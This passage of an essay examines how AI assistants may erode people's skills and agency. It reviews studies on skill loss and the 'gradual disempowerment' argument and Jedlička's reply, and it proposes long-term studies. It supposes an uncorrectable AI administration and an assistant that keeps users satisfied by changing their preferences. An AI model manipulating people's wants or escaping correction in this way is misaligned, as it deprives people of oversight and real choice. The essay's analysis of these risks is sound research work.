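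Randomized experiments give stronger evidence about cause, though over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, some with an AI that could supply the answers. They then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these, against 74% for those who never had it. But the researchers had excluded people who failed most of the early problems, and weak participants who had the AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for answers. In a second experiment, which tested everyone beforehand, the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%. People who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, but in the second experiment this difference could have been due to chance.

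How people had used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it.

| Group in the second experiment | Problems solved without AI | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 89% | 7% |

The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. People who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. They had also done better with the AI than they later did alone, so their assisted scores overstated their own ability. Ruth could overestimate her ability in the same way if ten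 years of well-run affairs convinced her that she could easily take over.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two major competitions. Having to compete without AI may have given the competitors a reason to keep practising properly. The study's own explanation is that the competitions select people who already use AI to support their practice instead of replacing it. On either explanation, some people use AI for years and keep their skills. Ruth has no competition to prepare for, but she could keep in practice by answering one letter in ten herself.

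### When institutions no longer need people

Ruth's ability to take back a decision also depends on what other patients do. Suppose her hospital has 10,000 patients and keeps its telephone line open as long as at least 2,000 of them use it. For each patient, having an assistant deal with the hospital is worth £30 a year, and knowing they could always ring up is worth £50 a year. One patient switching to an assistant almost never closes the line, so each patient gains £30 a year by switching. When they have all switched, the line closes and each is £20 a year worse off than at the start.

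Every patient made a reasonable decision, and every assistant did what its user would have chosen. The result resembles the liberal paradox, in which each man decided what he himself would read and both disliked the outcome. The patients had effective freedom over whether to use an assistant, but not over whether the hospital kept its telephone, which they would have kept if they had chosen together.

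A hospital that wants to please its patients might reopen the line. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions may lose their reasons to please anyone. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees it. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output.

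If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikes lose their force when the employer can do without the strikers, and people who earn less have less to spend. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, much as Pettit's potentate could ignore his subjects because he had oil. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. The problems also spread, since firms that grow rich from replacing people can use the money to change laws and public opinion.

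This can happen without any AI seeking power. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that does not, so even managers who dislike the trend have a reason to follow it. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain rich for some time, perhaps by owning capital or receiving a basic income, while losing the ability to direct what the economy produces. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

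Institutions may not stop serving us just because they do not need our work. Pensioners do little paid work, and elected governments still take great care not to upset them. But pensioners vote in countries where most other adults work and expect to grow old, so their position may not tell us much about a country where hardly anyone's work is needed.

People in such a country could keep their effective freedom in private matters, where each person's assistant follows her preferences. In public matters, they would depend on the ties between officials and the public that Pettit described. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, at least two of these ties, fear of the public and pressure from campaigners, could weaken. A well-designed AI administration might follow people's wishes without that pressure, and Sen could then say that they had effective freedom. But nobody could correct the administration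 if it stopped following their wishes, and it could keep everyone satisfied by changing what they wanted, like the assistant in the example of the two clinics.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that to keep meaningful agency, people need working institutions through which they can challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They do not need to supervise every action or understand every system. The paper adds that reasonable acts of delegation can together weaken those institutions, and that the loss of agency becomes a catastrophe if it is permanent. This requirement is close to Begon's collective capability but less demanding, since people could meet it without having voted on each arrangement in advance.

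### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out society's response. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He calls this technological determinism. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

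Jedlička names several processes that could change the path. People form movements and counter-movements, countries adopt technology at different speeds, and individuals often resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom. Beliefs can also change outcomes, as when a rumour of bankruptcy makes customers withdraw their money and ruins a sound bank. If enough people believed that AI was about to make them powerless, they might act long before it did.

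Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that people would try to use the state and public opinion to protect their economic power, while increasingly wealthy companies pushed both the other way. Jedlička is right that this makes the outcome a contest, and that we cannot tell from the argument who would win. But his own list of forces includes attachment to AI and path dependence, which makes early choices hard to undo, and he does not estimate how strong any of the forces is. His alternative is not especially comforting either, because he expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

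The timing of resistance seems crucial. Protests are most effective when institutions would lose a lot by ignoring them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI steadily reduces that loss. The patients could have saved the telephone line easily when 3,000 of them still used it. Once the hospital has dismissed the operators and rebuilt its booking system around assistants, the same patients would have to persuade it to spend money on a service that nobody uses.

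### What long-term studies would have to measure

Nobody has followed people for years while an AI made decisions for them. A good study would randomly assign volunteers an assistant that asks before it acts, one they can overrule, or no assistant, and follow them for several years. Any assistant that volunteers could not overrule would have to be limited to minor decisions, to protect them.

To study preferences, interviewers with no connection to the provider would ask everyone the same questions each year. If 40% of people with an assistant came to prefer a different clinic, compared with 25% of people without one, the assistant would probably account for the difference. The researchers would then show people what the assistant had told them and what it had left out, and let them discuss it with someone they trust. If nearly all of them kept their new preference, the assistant's influence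 would look like a well-informed friend's. If many dropped it, the assistant had been satisfying preferences it had created in ways its users reject.

Skills need a different test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) recommends measuring what people can do without help, after a delay, and on tasks unlike the ones they practised. For Ruth, that would mean dealing with an unfamiliar form some weeks after the assistant went silent. Researchers should also put deliberate mistakes in some of the assistant's proposals and count how many of them people catch in time. A veto is worth much less if people notice half as many mistakes in the fifth year as in the first. If those people recover their skills after a month of practice, as the Norwegian results suggest they might, they have lost the ability to supervise the assistant but can still do without it.

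Researchers can compare hospitals, councils and benefit offices that adopt AI at different times, although they cannot randomly assign whole societies. They could record whether complaints from the public still change anything, how long people without an assistant have to wait, and what happens when voters ask for an old service back. If complaints led to reversals as often as before, the forces Jedlička describes would still be operating. A rise in complaints while reversals became rarer would support the central step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

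If the loss is permanent, such a study could easily finish too late for anyone to act on its findings. The most useful figure to collect each year may therefore be how much money and time a hospital would need to go back to letting its patients speak to a person.
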